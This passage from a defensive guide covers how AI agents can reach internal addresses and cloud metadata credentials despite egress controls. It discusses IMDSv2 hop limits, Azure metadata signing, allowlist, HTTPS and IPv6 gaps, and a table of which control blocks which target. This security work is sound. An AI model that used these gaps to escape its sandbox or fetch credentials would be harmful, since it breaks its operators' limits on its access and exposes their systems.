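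Amazon's IMDSv2 also sends its token in packets with a default hop limit of 1, which can stop an agent in a container from receiving it. Each device that forwards a packet subtracts one from the limit and drops the packet if the limit reaches zero. The virtual machine has to forward packets to a container behind its own virtual network, so the container usually doesn't receive the token, while a program running directly on the virtual machine does.

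Customers can weaken both protections. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, they can make the token optional, so that the service also answers requests without one, and set the hop limit as high as 64. Machines using the Amazon Linux 2023 image require the token by default but have a hop limit of 2 so that containers can use the service, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. An operator who runs an agent in a container on this image should lower the limit to 1, unless something in a container needs the credentials.

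Azure's header doesn't stop other software on the machine from querying the metadata service. Microsoft says the service is open to all processes and suggests using firewall rules to restrict access, but calls these rules "default-open" because the service still responds if someone disables them. Microsoft's newer Metadata Security Protocol requires a signature on every request. A small program on the virtual machine intercepts each request, identifies the process that sent it, checks that process against an allowlist and adds the signature. The service rejects requests that bypass this program because they have no signature. The default permissions still let every user on the machine query the service, so an operator has to write a stricter allowlist to exclude the agent.

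### Where egress control fails

Egress control can't separate harmful requests to a permitted host from legitimate ones. An organisation might put its internal package registry on the allowlist so that a coding agent can install software. The agent could then also send requests to publish or delete packages, and only the registry's own permissions would stop them. GitHub's open-source firewall extends an entry to all subdomains, so permitting `example.com` also permits `internal.example.com` unless the operator blocks it explicitly.

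Some internal addresses are on allowlists because the machine needs them. GitHub's recommended hosts for Copilot include 168.63.129.16, Azure's platform address, so a page-fetching tool needs its own check to reject that address.

With `https`, a network proxy can normally read a URL's domain name but not its encrypted path, so it can't permit `/docs` on an internal server while blocking `/admin`. The gateway and the fetcher have the complete URL before encryption, so they can apply such a rule.

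A proxy can decrypt the traffic if the agent's machine trusts a certificate that the proxy controls. GitHub's firewall offers this as an option, with a new certificate for each session that lasts at most one day. The drawbacks are that the proxy can then read everything in the request and the response, and that programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. Permit.io leaves decryption off by default. In that mode, its proxy also can't recheck an open connection, so a tunnel to a host that an operator has just forbidden continues until the client closes it or it has been idle too long.

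The firewall rules in force can also differ from what the operator intended. DefenseClaw's compiler writes firewall rules, but an administrator has to install them. The `policy reload` command updates the policy that DefenseClaw uses, but not the operating system's firewall. An operator who adds an internal address to the policy and runs only that command might wrongly believe that the machine now blocks the address.

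Host names cause errors in firewall rules because the operating system filters by address. DefenseClaw looks up each permitted domain when it generates the rules. If the domain moves to a new address, the rules block the real site and may permit whoever receives the old address. Depot, which runs build machines for software developers, keeps the lookup and the rule consistent by writing the address into the machine's hosts file. Depot also warns that any process with administrator rights can change its filter rules.

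Egress rules also often omit IPv6. On Linux, iptables rules apply only to IPv4, so an operator has to write separate rules for IPv6. Amazon's metadata service uses the IPv6 address fd00:ec2::254 if the customer enables it, and Google's uses fd20:ce::254 on IPv6-only machines. A rule that blocks 169.254.169.254 covers neither address, but a scanner that rejects the unique local block fc00::/7 catches both.

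Monitoring can have the same blind spots as enforcement. Cisco's *Egress observer* documents a tool that lists a machine's open connections and proposes an allowlist from them. The tool inspects only IPv4 and removes private, loopback and link-local addresses from the results. That is reasonable for a list of public services, but a team that used the tool to look for SSRF would miss an attack in progress.

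### Which place stops which target

The network column in this table assumes default-deny rules on addresses and ports, enforced on the machine or container where the request starts. The fetcher column assumes that the fetcher performs all six steps of the check.

| Target | Gateway | Fetcher | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback address written in a tool call | Detects | Blocks | Blocks only with a host rule or a separate namespace |
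| Private or metadata address written in a tool call | Detects | Blocks | Blocks |
| Internal address in an unusual spelling | Detects if it canonicalises | Blocks | Blocks |
| Ordinary host name with an internal address | Usually misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Internal address reached by redirect or DNS rebinding | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Internal machine at a public-looking address | Needs the company's list | Needs the company's list | Blocks unless permitted |
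| Internal address requested by model-written code | Usually misses | Misses | Blocks |
| Internal image address loaded by a user's browser | Detects if the address is written out | Not involved | Needs rules on the user's machine |
| Dangerous path on a permitted `https` host | Detects with a path rule | Blocks with a path rule | Misses without decryption |
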